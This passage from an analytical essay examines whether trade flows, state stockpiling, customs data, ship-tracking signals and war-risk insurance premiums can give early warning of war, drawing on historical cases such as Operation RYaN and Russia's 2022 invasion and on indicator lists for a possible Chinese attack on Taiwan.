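The timing of changes in trade is not much help to forecasters. Two years before a rivalry began, trade was about 8 percent higher than usual. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that firms may have been stocking up on foreign parts and materials. Trade hardly fell in the first ten years of a rivalry, and after that it was about 25 percent below normal. The overall effect of rivalry on trade was strong in the Cold War and close to zero after 1990, so an estimate for the whole period may overstate the effect a forecaster would see today.

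Expectations also affect how trade responds once a dispute starts. Li and Sacko (2002), in *The (Ir)Relevance of militarized interstate dispute for international trade*, studied disputes from 1870 to 1992 using the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that firms use all the information they have and make no systematic mistakes. Under this theory, firms adjust to an expected dispute in advance, so its outbreak changes trade little, while a surprise dispute affects trade only after it starts. A detector that relies on firms' behaviour would therefore work better for wars that people already feared than for surprise wars, which forecasters most need to detect.

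The best-known estimates of the damage that war does to trade are of little use for studying the years before a war. In *Collateral Damage*, Glick and Taylor (2010) compared two countries' trade during and after a war with the same pair's trade in other years, including the years just before the war. When they added up the cost of the two world wars, they treated trade in 1913 and 1938 as normal. They also tested whether a pair's trade two years earlier predicted war between 1870 and 1997. Much like Martin and colleagues, they found that it helped predict which pairs fought but not when.

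Almost all of this research uses yearly figures, which would hide a drop in trade in the last few weeks before a war. If two countries' trade halves in November and December and war breaks out on 1 January, the yearly total falls by only about 8 percent. *Trade, Political Distance and the World Trade Organization* (Hardwick, 2025) cites a study of China's monthly trade with its main partners from 1990 to 2013, which found that political shocks affected trade, usually for less than three months. Trade responded fast enough to matter for a warning, though none of those shocks led to a war.

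### Trade between enemies

The First World War is hard to reconcile with the idea that trade falls before a war. According to the political scientists Joanne Gowa and Raymond Hicks, Germany's future enemies supplied over half its imports before the war. That figure rules out a long, large-scale withdrawal from this trade, though not a late dip in the summer of 1914.

Trade also continued after the First World War began. Britain allowed some trade with its enemies until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice. At the start of the war it restricted only about a fifth of the goods that it would eventually ban, and a year later about half of them were still legal. Such trade can make sense because the war may end before some exports add to the enemy's military strength, and because some imports are essential and available only from the enemy.

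Goods can also reach an enemy through neutral countries. Feldman and Sadeh (2018), in *War and Third-party Trade*, report that British exports to Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands tripled in 1914, and that shipments to Denmark rose ninefold. Some of this replaced lost markets, and some probably went on to Germany. Anyone watching only British exports to Germany would have seen a collapse, even though part of that trade was now recorded as exports to neutral countries. Before a war, firms can use the same route to hide their business with a future enemy.

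Trade's response to later wars varied a good deal. India and Pakistan kept trading during their first war over Kashmir, from 1947 to 1949, but cut trade as soon as the Kargil war began in 1999. Britain and Argentina cut theirs at once in 1982. *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Barbieri and Levy, 1999) tested whether war changed the path of trade between seven pairs of countries in the period since 1870. In most cases it found no significant effect, although trade sometimes fell for a while. Seven pairs are too few to overturn the large average falls in bigger samples, but a forecaster judges one pair at a time, and in a single pair trade may hardly react to the war itself, let alone to the prospect of one.

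### How a detector would work

To notice that trade has fallen too far, a forecaster needs an estimate of what it should have been. One method is the gravity model, a formula that predicts trade between two countries from their economic size and the distance between them. Hardwick uses the current standard form:

Expected trade from A to B = exp(exporter effect + importer effect + pair effect)

The exporter effect captures whatever raised or lowered all of A's exports that year, such as a strike or a recession, and the importer effect does the same for B's imports. The pair effect is the usual strength of trade between the two, which reflects distance, language and history. The difference between actual and expected trade is specific to this pair in this year.

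Estimating the exporter and importer effects requires figures from nearly all of the two countries' trading partners, and those figures arrive slowly. For monthly monitoring, a forecaster can make a simpler prediction by taking the pair's trade in the same month last year, which allows for seasonal effects such as harvests and holidays, and scaling it by the growth in the importer's purchases from all other countries.

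Suppose country A's imports from all other countries are 4 percent higher than last year, so the forecaster expects its imports from country B to grow at the same rate. In ordinary months, imports from B differ from the prediction by about 8 percent (one standard deviation), and the forecaster flags any shortfall of more than 16 percent. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, compare a case in which importers fear a war with one in which nobody does but A puts a tariff on B's goods on 1 July.

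| Month | Last year | Predicted | Actual, fear of war | Gap | Actual, tariff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 110 | 114 | 112 | −2% | 116 | +1% |
| May | 120 | 125 | 121 | −3% | 138 | +11% |
| June | 115 | 120 | 104 | −13% | 143 | +20% |
| July | 105 | 109 | 84 | −23% | 84 | −23% |
| August | 95 | 99 | 66 | −33% | 66 | −33% |

Both cases produce the same flags in July and August. The tariff case also has a bulge in imports in May and June, when importers rushed goods in before the deadline. The bulge suggests a tariff but doesn't prove one, since importers who fear war may also stock up, as they may have done before the rivalries in Garfinkel's data. The attacking government's purchases can also raise imports while private firms withdraw.

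A fall in prices produces the same flag, because customs agencies usually report the value of trade, which is price multiplied by quantity. If B sells A only oil and the oil price drops by 23 percent, A's July imports from B fall from the predicted 109 million dollars to 84 million even though A buys the same number of barrels. The forecaster can avoid this mistake by using weights or barrels instead of dollars, or by checking whether the value of A's oil imports from other suppliers also fell.

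Political quarrels are harder to filter out because, like the approach of war, they affect trade between one pair of countries and not others. Thoenig's survey of the research reports that trade between France and the United States fell by about 9 percent after France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2002 and 2003, although there were no sanctions and no risk of war between them. It also reports that countries whose leaders met the Dalai Lama traded less with China the following year. *How War Distorts International Trade* (Capoani, Shnaider and Martini, 2026) cites an estimate that diplomatic flare-ups and boycotts reduce trade by 8.6 percent on average. A forecaster who lowered the threshold to catch small falls in trade before wars would flag many quarrels like these.

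The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many pairs of countries the forecaster watches. The data that Garfinkel and her co-authors used contain 17,988 pairs of trading countries. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, trade in about 2.3 percent of peaceful pairs will be more than two standard deviations below the prediction in any month, which produces about 410 false alarms a month. New interstate wars have begun about once every 23 months on average, so the forecaster would get over 9,000 false alarms per war. A computer can easily scan thousands of series, but somebody would still have to sort through the alarms.

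Limiting the detector to strategic rivals would keep false flags manageable. At the same error rate, the 51 rivalries that existed in 2010 would produce about 14 a year. In the 1950–2019 data, rivals were in conflict in almost 6 percent of years, compared with 0.03 percent for other pairs. The threshold would still miss many wars. If trade does run 16 percent below normal before a conflict, ordinary variation would hide the fall in about half of all months.

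A detector that compares each month with the previous year also stops flagging a decline that lasts. Thoenig cites research showing that Ukraine's exports to Russia fell from 25.7 percent of its total exports in 2012 to 9.9 percent in 2016, while Russia's share of its imports fell from 32.4 to 13.1 percent. The detector would have flagged this fall as it happened, but the cause was the conflict that began in 2014. Within a year or two, the lower level would have become the baseline. In 2016, six years before the full-scale invasion, Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner.

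### How fast customs data arrive

In the example, suppose war breaks out on 15 September. The United States publishes its monthly trade by partner about five weeks after the month ends. If country A did the same, its July figure would appear around 4 September, giving 11 days' warning based on one flagged month. The much larger gap for August would appear in early October, three weeks into the war.

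Some agencies are faster. China's customs service releases totals for its main partners within about two weeks, and South Korea publishes figures for the first 20 days of a month almost immediately. Fast releases usually contain little detail, and might give total exports to a neighbour without separating machine parts from fruit. UN Comtrade, the United Nations database that most researchers use, collects figures from national agencies. Some countries send theirs within months, while others send them more than a year late or not at all. Comtrade is good for studying past wars and for building a detector, but its data often arrive too late to run one.

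When a country doesn't publish its trade data, forecasters can estimate its imports by adding up what other countries report selling to it. Researchers call these estimates mirror statistics. Garfinkel and her co-authors similarly use the importer's figure where there is one and the exporter's where there isn't.

Importing and exporting countries rarely report the same value for the same trade. Importers usually include freight and insurance and exporters usually leave them out, so the exporter may record a shipment at $100 and the importer at $106. If the importer stops publishing data and the forecaster switches to the exporter's figures, trade appears to fall by almost 6 percent. Goods that pass through a third country cause larger errors, because the exporter may record the port where they were unloaded and the importer may record the place where they were made.

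After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures, and it later resumed with broad totals only. Analysts could still reconstruct much of Russia's trade from mirror statistics, the records kept by trading partners such as China, Turkey, India and the European Union. They could not do so for partners that also withheld their figures, or for goods that smugglers or sanctions evaders had mislabelled.

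Russia stopped publishing trade data only after the attack, so the gap gave no warning. A government that stopped beforehand might reveal its plans, but late and missing returns are so common that a gap would be suspicious only after a long record of punctual releases. War also leaves gaps in the historical data that researchers use to test their methods. Glick and Taylor had trade and GDP figures during the fighting for only about 75 warring pairs, although their data include over 300 pairs once the ten years after each war are counted. The countries that fought hardest had often stopped collecting figures. Ship tracking is a faster substitute in the final weeks before an attack, since it doesn't depend on a customs office in either country.

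## Stockpiling and other preparation by a state that plans to attack

Customs returns record purchases by governments as well as firms. A government that plans a war knows about it in advance and can stock up on whatever its enemies are likely to cut off.

An attacker may face a blockade or sanctions that cut off its trade and payments. It can prepare by importing more fuel, food and metal than it uses, and by limiting exports of goods that its army and factories will need. Most foreign reserves are deposits with, or loans to, other countries' banks and governments, which can freeze them. Before a war, the attacker's central bank might therefore sell dollars and euros and buy gold that it can keep at home.

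These precautions cost money, since stored oil earns no interest and stored grain slowly spoils. A government that pays for them probably expects trouble, though not necessarily a war it plans to start.

The speed of stockpiling helps distinguish a planned war from ordinary caution. Suppose a country imports 10 million barrels of oil a day and wants to store enough to survive a six-month blockade, or about 1.8 billion barrels. Building that stock in one year would take an extra 5 million barrels a day, a 50 percent increase in imports that oil traders would notice. Building it over ten years would take only an extra half a million barrels a day, which looks like ordinary growth.

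Forecasters can also check the price at which a state buys. Traders and cautious governments stock up on oil when it is cheap, whereas a government with a war date in mind may have to buy when it is expensive. New buyers are another possible sign, because a state in a hurry may send companies into the market that have never bought the product before. Forecasters then have to compare these purchases with the normal trend in demand. Gustavo Ferreira, an agricultural officer in the US Army, suggests doing this for China's soybeans, most of which become animal feed. If imports rise quickly while the number of farm animals does not, the extra beans are probably going into storage.

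### Germany and Japan before the Second World War

In a secret memorandum of August 1936, Hitler demanded that Germany's army and economy be ready for war within four years. The resulting Four Year Plan expanded production of synthetic fuel and rubber, so that Germany could withstand a blockade like Britain's in the First World War. Germany was too short of foreign currency to buy large stocks abroad. It entered the war with about 15 million barrels of oil, roughly four months' supply at the 1938 rate of use.

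Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small government office, followed these efforts through the 1930s and treated German rearmament as a serious threat. But its reports of shortages also encouraged British planners to believe that Germany could not fight for long. A forecaster who expected an attacker to build up large stockpiles first would have wrongly taken the shortages as a sign that Germany was not about to attack. Germany also reduced its exposure to a blockade by signing a trade agreement with the Soviet Union on 19 August 1939, 13 days before it invaded Poland.

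Japan had built a large oil reserve, around 50 million barrels, by the end of the 1930s. In July 1940, American officials noticed that it was trying to buy unusual quantities of aviation fuel. They rightly took this as a sign that Japan planned to expand further in Asia, and the United States restricted exports of the best grades. The restrictions added to Japan's fear of losing its supplies, which is the condition that Copeland's theory treats as dangerous. The American embargo later made Japan's oil imports collapse, so there was no last surge in imports before Pearl Harbor.

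### Russia's reserves and Europe's gas before 2022

After Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, its government set out to make the economy less vulnerable. In *Economic Indicators of Chinese Military Action against Taiwan* (2022), Gerard DiPippo, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), writes that Russia built up its reserves, moved them out of dollars, kept its budget tight and tried to replace foreign computer equipment. He says observers treated these measures as defensive before 2022.

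Russia's central bank held over 40 percent of its reserves in dollars in 2017 and only about 11 percent by January 2022, but it made the largest shift in 2018, four years before the invasion of Ukraine. It also kept large reserves in euros, pounds and yen, which Western governments could reach. When the war began, they froze about $300 billion, roughly half the total. A central bank preparing for that war would presumably have moved the money, so either the government did not tell it about the invasion or nobody expected such a severe response. The changes in Russia's reserves were therefore visible as long-term preparation, but there was no short-term preparation that would have helped to date the war.

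Gas supplies were a more timely sign. In 2021 Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, kept supplying its long-term customers in Europe but sold little extra, and it let the European storage sites it controlled run low before the winter. On 12 January 2022, six weeks before the invasion, Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, said that Gazprom's sites accounted for half of the European Union's storage shortfall although they made up a tenth of the EU's storage capacity. He noted that the low supplies coincided with tension over Ukraine.

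Birol accused Russia of withholding gas but did not predict an invasion. Russia had other possible motives. It had to refill its own storage after a cold winter, and it wanted Germany to approve Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline under the Baltic Sea. Low storage in Europe would also have given Russia leverage in negotiations, even if no war followed. By January, Russian troops were already massed on Ukraine's border, and the gas figures mattered mainly because of those troops.

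Gabriel Collins and Steven Miles, energy researchers at Rice University in Texas, suggest that China may have known Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. They examined over 600 purchases of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. From September 2021 to the end of February 2022, Chinese companies bought more than 91 percent of the LNG sold worldwide under term deals, which typically run for four years or longer. Nine of the state-owned buyers had never bought gas before, and the companies secured more near-term deliveries than was usual for China.

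The purchases pass all four tests, since they were fast, expensive, unusual for China and partly made by new buyers. But they look less unusual over a longer period. PE Media Network's *LNG short-term liquidity goes into reverse* reports that Chinese buyers took 26 million of the 70 million tonnes a year contracted long-term in all of 2021, or 37 percent. Ji and Xue, in *China's long-term LNG contracts surge*, put the share at 40 percent. A researcher who already knows when a war began, and picks out the six months before it, is likely to find something unusual in them.

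The Middle East Institute also offers a commercial explanation, attributing China's record contracts to a wish to guarantee supply and protect against prices that the European squeeze was pushing up. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2022) at Columbia University found that half of the recent Chinese contracts it studied ran for at least 20 years and that some would not start until 2026 or later. Such contracts are a poor way to prepare for a war a few months away. Collins and Miles were the first to discuss the pattern publicly, and they did so after the invasion, so nobody outside the trade appears to have read it as a warning in time.

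### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union once tried to forecast an attack by watching for preparations of this kind. In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA. He announced a joint effort with military intelligence to detect it, called RYaN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls RYaN the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

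One part of the system was a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979. The most detailed public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990). The model combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

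The model set the power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. At 40, the Soviet Union would be so weak that the United States might be tempted to strike. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

This number measured how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind, and it contained no direct evidence of an American plan to attack. A stagnating Soviet economy could move it towards the danger line even if the United States did nothing. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union would have attacked first within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no sign that the military had tied any plans to the model, and could not tell how much the model influenced the leadership.

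The other part relied on people. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of tasks, which it linked to the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany that year. It estimated that these missiles could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes some of the 20 tasks, using documents from the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service. For instance, officers were to estimate how much blood was in blood banks and to watch the heads of churches and banks.

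By 1984 the KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators, covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes crowded parking near the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and several officials leaving the same dinner early. The KGB also looked for blood drives, the movement of art, the stockpiling of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle.

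Some of these signs reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared. Others reflected the memory of Germany's invasion in 1941, which took the Soviet Union by surprise. They were much better suited to detecting a war that takes months to prepare than a nuclear strike. The United States kept a third of its strategic nuclear forces permanently on alert, and these could have attacked without any extra oil or blood supplies.

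The number of indicators was itself a problem. In 1986 the East German service reported that it could cover 226 of the 292. If each had a 5 percent chance of looking unusual in a peaceful month, about 11 would look unusual in such a month on average. Schaefer and his co-authors found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, and no record of how many unusual ones would have amounted to a warning. The two services apparently never dealt properly with the risk of a false alarm.

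The KGB's instructions made false alarms more likely. Stations had to report every two weeks even when they had nothing to report, and officers had to pass on alarming information whether or not they believed it. Moscow then became more worried and asked for more information. The London officers who worked on RYaN did not think an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and some felt that the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports.

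The danger was greatest from 7 to 11 November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new procedures and moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert. Soviet war plans had long assumed that a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a raised alert at American bases and look for signs of a nuclear strike.

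Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. They suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. The alert ended by 11 November. The American officers running the exercise did nothing in response. The Advisory Board thought this was the right choice, though the officers had made it on instinct and without guidance. If they had raised their own alert, Soviet observers would have had a real warning sign to report.

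Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Andropov told the East German security minister in 1981 that the Americans wanted military superiority but were not willing to start a war. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told colleagues in 1983 that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without good reason. Fischer, whose 1997 study concluded that the scare was real, later wrote that the stark tone of the KGB's cables had influenced him too much. President Reagan asked whether Soviet fear was genuine or propaganda, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, thinks it was both.

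In two official estimates in 1984, American analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. The Advisory Board rejected that conclusion in 1990, and wrote that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger" without meaning to. It recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation, estimate its probability, and separately estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda may have been the most likely explanation in 1984, but treating real fear as propaganda could have led the United States to hold exercises that provoked an attack.

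The Soviet economy showed signs of preparation for war at the time. Factories switched from tractors to tanks, and the country built fewer civilian aircraft to make room for military transports. The army also stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet Union was probably afraid of being attacked, but an outside forecaster could easily have thought it was preparing to attack. Stockpiles and arms production can show that a government expects war, but not necessarily who it thinks will start it.

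The United States had a similar system. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes a list of 123 types of action that the Soviet Union or China might take before a war. One was active reconnaissance, but no war followed when a Soviet bomber flew over an American aircraft carrier.

### Indicator lists for an attack on Taiwan

Most current work on economic preparation concerns China, which claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. DiPippo wrote his 2022 list when some American policymakers feared that China would attack within 18 months, which it did not do. He separates policies that take years from measures a government would take in the last months, weeks or days before an attack.

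He considers the slow policies useless for telling whether China plans a war. China is stockpiling commodities, replacing foreign technology, and moving its trade and lending towards neutral countries. These steps would help it in a war, but they would also help it deter or survive American sanctions in peacetime. His eight short-term indicators are harder to explain away:

- tighter controls on moving money out of the country
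- a freeze on foreign-owned financial assets in China
- rapid sales of Chinese assets abroad, with the money brought home
- a surge in stocks of emergency supplies such as medicine
- a halt to key exports, such as critical minerals, refined fuel or food
- rationing of imported goods such as oil and gas
- diversion of materials to military production
- limits on foreign travel by elites and essential workers

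John Culver, a former CIA analyst of East Asia, added military signs and dates. Culver (2022), in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*, expects an invasion to be visible long before it starts:

| Time before the attack | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|
| A year or more | A surge in the production of missiles and rockets |
| Six to 12 months | A halt to discharges from the armed forces |
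| Three to six months | Most regular training stops while units overhaul nearly all their major equipment |
| Three to four months | National mobilisation, with the state taking over civilian ships, aircraft, trains and lorries |

One step on this list has already been a false alarm. China halted military discharges in 2007, when it was putting pressure on Taiwan before an election there, and no war followed. The later steps are stronger evidence, because China has not ordered national mobilisation since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam.

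The two lists reflect different views of secrecy. Culver thinks an invasion would be too large to hide. DiPippo thinks China might sacrifice economic readiness for secrecy and delay many of the economic measures until after the fighting began. Both could be right, since shipyards and barracks are harder to hide than a decision to postpone rationing. In that case, the military signs would appear months before an invasion, but most of the economic ones would come too late to give warning.

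The newest list gives more weight to food. The Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, an American think tank, published it on 17 November 2026, after four researchers had reviewed China's past decisions to use force. 黃 (2026), in *美智庫列攻台預警 糧食與後勤也入列*, a Taiwanese news summary, gives the six main indicators:

- larger farm stockpiles and better grain transport
- "red lines" that China communicates to its opponents
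- new military leaders
- infrastructure that both civilians and the army can use
- a marked increase in military activity in disputed areas
- larger military logistics and the mobilisation of troops

The report lists nine supporting indicators, including propaganda campaigns and cancelled diplomatic programmes. It has separate checklists for missile strikes, a blockade and a full invasion, which is sensible because a blockade would need less preparation than an invasion. It does not claim that all these signs have appeared.

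China already does much of what is on the list. *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (Ha, 2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, judges that China is probably improving its ability to use civilian resources for military purposes. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ran war games on Taiwan, warned in *The Taiwan scenarios 2* that the early signs of an attack might look much like China's routine pressure. If the routine level of activity keeps rising, unusual activity also becomes harder to identify.

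### What China bought in 2025 and 2026

Oil is the most obvious commodity to watch. China imports nearly three-quarters of the oil it uses, and Collins considers a rise in its reserves one of the best available indicators of war. China added several hundred thousand barrels a day to its stocks during 2025. But the price of oil fell that year from about $80 a barrel to about $60, and any importer might stock up when oil is cheap.

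The 2026 war with Iran then gave China good reason to hold more oil, whatever it intends towards Taiwan. About half of China's imported crude comes from the Middle East, much of it through the Strait of Hormuz, where the war disrupted shipping. If China refills its tanks quickly after the war, at high prices, the purchases will look the same as stockpiling for an attack.

Soybeans are in principle a better clue than oil because they do not keep as long. A government cannot build a ten-year reserve of them, so it would have to build a wartime stock fairly soon before the war. *Can soybeans save Taiwan?* (Lehner, 2026) discusses an argument by Joel Wuthnow, an expert on China's military, that the difficulty of storing soybeans for long could even deter an attack. Wuthnow assumes that China's stocks would last only a few months, but Lehner doubts this because dry beans in modern storage may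 keep for a year or more. Lehner also asks whether Chinese leaders would fear public anger over less meat and cooking oil.

China's soybean imports reached a record in 2025, but the trade war with the United States distorted them. China bought heavily from Brazil and imported no American soybeans in September. Someone tracking only Brazil's exports would have seen a surge, but much of it replaced American supplies. China's grain reserves are harder to judge because their size is a state secret. An official said in 2021 that the wheat reserve could meet 18 months of demand. China has pursued food security for decades, and it normally holds large stocks.

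The clearest false alarm involved metals. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, and its exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. A halt to exports of critical minerals is on DiPippo's short list of warning signs, but China imposed these restrictions in response to American tariffs.

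China's central bank also reported buying gold every month in 2025, even as the price reached record highs, so its purchases pass the test of buying against the price. A country that fears sanctions would want gold, particularly after Russia lost access to reserves it held abroad. But other central banks were also buying gold, and the largest reported buyer in 2024 was Poland, which is not suspected of planning an attack.

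China's gas purchases look more like commercial trading than stockpiling. EnergyNow (2026) reports that the five main Chinese buyers of American LNG chartered 3.3 million tons of it in the year to February 2026 and delivered the vast majority to Europe. Their contracts let them resell the gas anywhere. A country stockpiling fuel for a war would be more likely to bring it home.

### How much one indicator should change a forecast

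A forecaster can use Bayes' rule and a base rate to estimate how far each of these indicators should move a forecast. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023 and found that forecasters thought the danger was growing but still rated the overall risk of war as low. For illustration, a 2 percent yearly chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is a plausible base rate.

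The other numbers below are rough judgements, because no country has attacked often enough for anyone to measure them.

| Indicator | Chance of seeing it in a year that leads to an attack | Chance in a peaceful year | A 2 percent risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in food and oil stocks | 95 percent | 85 percent | 2.2 percent |
| A sudden surge that is fast, expensive, off-trend and involves new buyers | 50 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent |
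| A freeze on foreign assets while state funds rush home | 25 percent | 0.5 percent | 51 percent |

The 85 percent in the first row is based on China, which appears to have added to its stockpiles in every year from 2021 to 2026 without attacking Taiwan. Six years is a short record, so the true figure could be lower. If it were 60 percent, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing stockpiling six years in a row, and stockpiling would raise the 2 percent risk to about 3 percent. Farm stockpiles alone should therefore move a forecast by about one percentage point at most. The effect may be even smaller, because forecasters already know about the stockpiles and have presumably allowed for them in the 2 percent.

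A sudden surge deserves more attention, though at 9 percent such a warning would still be wrong about ten times in 11. The 50 percent reflects mixed historical cases, since Japan's oil imports collapsed before its attack and Russia left half its reserves exposed. Freezing foreign assets, in the last row, would be a very strong sign because governments hardly ever do it in peacetime, but it would probably come only days before the attack, if at all.

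The indicators are also not independent, because tariffs alone explain much of China's switch to Brazilian soybeans, its limits on rare-earth exports and its resale of American gas.

The absence of preparation can be more informative than its presence. Suppose that China has a 0.5 percent chance of invading Taiwan in the next three months, and that nine in ten invasions would require a mobilisation that outsiders could see. If they see none, the chance drops to about 0.05 percent. Culver reasoned this way in October 2022, when some officials feared a war by 2024. He pointed out that preparations for such a war should already have begun but had not. He was right, but this is weak support for his method, because anyone who predicted peace would also have been right. The argument is also weaker for a blockade or a missile strike, which China could launch with far less preparation.

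## Ship movements, freight rates and war-risk insurance

Most large merchant ships must broadcast AIS signals that give their identity, position and draught (how deep they sit in the water). Receivers on land and satellites pick up these signals almost at once, so a forecaster can follow traffic on a route day by day. Shipowners and insurers also quote prices every working day for voyages into dangerous waters.

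### From ship signals to trade figures

PortWatch, a public platform of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses AIS ship-tracking data to estimate seaborne trade. Arslanalp, Exton and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Nowcasting Country-level Trade Estimates using IMF PortWatch*. Analysts draw a boundary around each port and count a port call when a ship stays inside it for long enough. They then compare the ship's draught on arrival and departure, because a ship floats higher after unloading.

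Suppose a bulk carrier sinks one centimetre deeper for every 65 tonnes it takes on. If it arrives with a draught of 13 metres and leaves at 7 metres, it has unloaded about 39,000 tonnes, or somewhat more if it took on seawater as ballast. The analysts multiply the tonnes by the average price per tonne of the country's imports in that type of ship, updated using world prices. At $250 a tonne, this cargo is worth about $9.8 million. Adding up the month's cargoes at all the country's ports gives its seaborne imports.

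The IMF can publish these estimates within seven working days. Brazil releases its first official figures about as quickly, but Jamaica can take three months. Arslanalp and colleagues checked the estimates for five countries by comparing yearly growth in each month from 2020 to 2024 with official figures:

| Country | Correlation for import values | Correlation for export values |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.86 | 0.95 |
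| Japan | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Brazil | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Jamaica | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Samoa | 0.38 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two series always moved together. The typical error for American imports was 0.62 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points if a country's import growth usually varies by 10 points. This was not an out-of-sample test, so errors in live use could be larger.

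An error of 6 points would hide most falls in trade between two hostile countries. Even the 16 percent shortfall that Garfinkel and her co-authors found before conflicts would lower a country's total imports by only 1.6 percent if the future enemy supplied a tenth of them. A forecaster watching two particular countries therefore has to follow individual voyages between them. AIS suits this well, though it gives the ship's next port and not the cargo's final destination.

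Draught also reflects only the net change in a ship's load. If a container ship unloads 5,000 tonnes and loads another 5,000 at the same port, its draught stays the same and the trade does not appear in the estimate. This often happens at ports such as Kingston in Jamaica, where ships exchange containers bound for other countries. The IMF team corrects for this with the port's own container counts, which arrive more slowly than the ship data.

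Ship data also miss goods that travel by air, rail or pipeline. American imports surged in early 2025 as companies hurried to beat new tariffs, but the surge barely showed up in PortWatch data because much of it was gold, medicines and electronics arriving by plane. Ship data could miss a government's stockpiling of gold or electronic parts before a war for the same reason.

### How insurers price the danger of war

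Shipowners buy war insurance separately from ordinary cover. An owner pays for a yearly policy, and the insurer can charge an additional premium each time the ship enters a high-risk area, according to *US, UK and Israeli ships charged three times more than others* in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. The additional premium is a percentage of the ship's value and usually buys seven days of cover. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the owner of a $100 million tanker pays $200,000 for the voyage. Insurers adjust the rate for the owner's record, the size of the fleet and any link to a country that might be a target.

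If an insurer only needs to break even, the premium is an average of what it would need in war and in peace:

Premium = P(war) × wartime rate + (1 − P(war)) × peacetime rate

In the last week before the strikes on Iran, war-risk insurance for a Gulf voyage cost about 0.2 percent of the ship's value. Shortly afterwards, insurers were quoting 1.5 to 3 percent for the Strait of Hormuz. If the wartime rate is taken as 2 percent and peacetime sailing is assumed to carry no risk, the earlier premium implies a 10 percent chance that war would break out that week. With a more realistic peacetime rate of 0.15 percent, the chance falls to under 3 percent. Allowing for insurers' costs lowers it further.

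A premium therefore contains information about the coming week at most. An insurer that expects war next month can sell cover for this week at the ordinary price and raise it later. Dorothea Ioannou, the head of the American P&I Club, a mutual insurer, told S&P Global that underwriters tend to keep premiums low in peacetime because they can reprice their cover once a conflict begins. Competition also keeps premiums low, since an insurer that charges for a war its rivals think unlikely will lose customers.

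### Listing dates as forecasts

The Joint War Committee, a group of underwriters from Lloyd's of London and other London insurers, publishes the list of high-risk waters that most of the market uses. It normally meets every quarter. Once an area is listed, an owner must tell the insurer before sailing there, and the two then negotiate the price, according to The Maritime Executive's *Joint War Committee Lists the Black Sea Waters of Ukraine and Russia* (2022).

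Each change to the list has a date and names particular waters, so anyone can compare it with what happened next. But it has no probability or deadline, so the forecaster has to decide how long to wait before counting it as a false alarm. The list also covers piracy and terrorism, which is why the Gulf of Guinea is on it.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2019: adds the United Arab Emirates, Oman and the Gulf of Oman | Attackers had already sabotaged four tankers off Fujairah on 12 May. No war followed |
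| 15 February 2022: adds Ukrainian and Russian waters in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov | Russia invaded Ukraine nine days later |
| 18 December 2023: adds Guyana's offshore oil and gas installations | Venezuela claims much of Guyana, but the two have not gone to war |
| June 2025: no change | Israel attacked Iran on 13 June |
| 3 March 2026: adds five more countries around the Gulf and the Red Sea | The United States and Israel had attacked Iran three days earlier |

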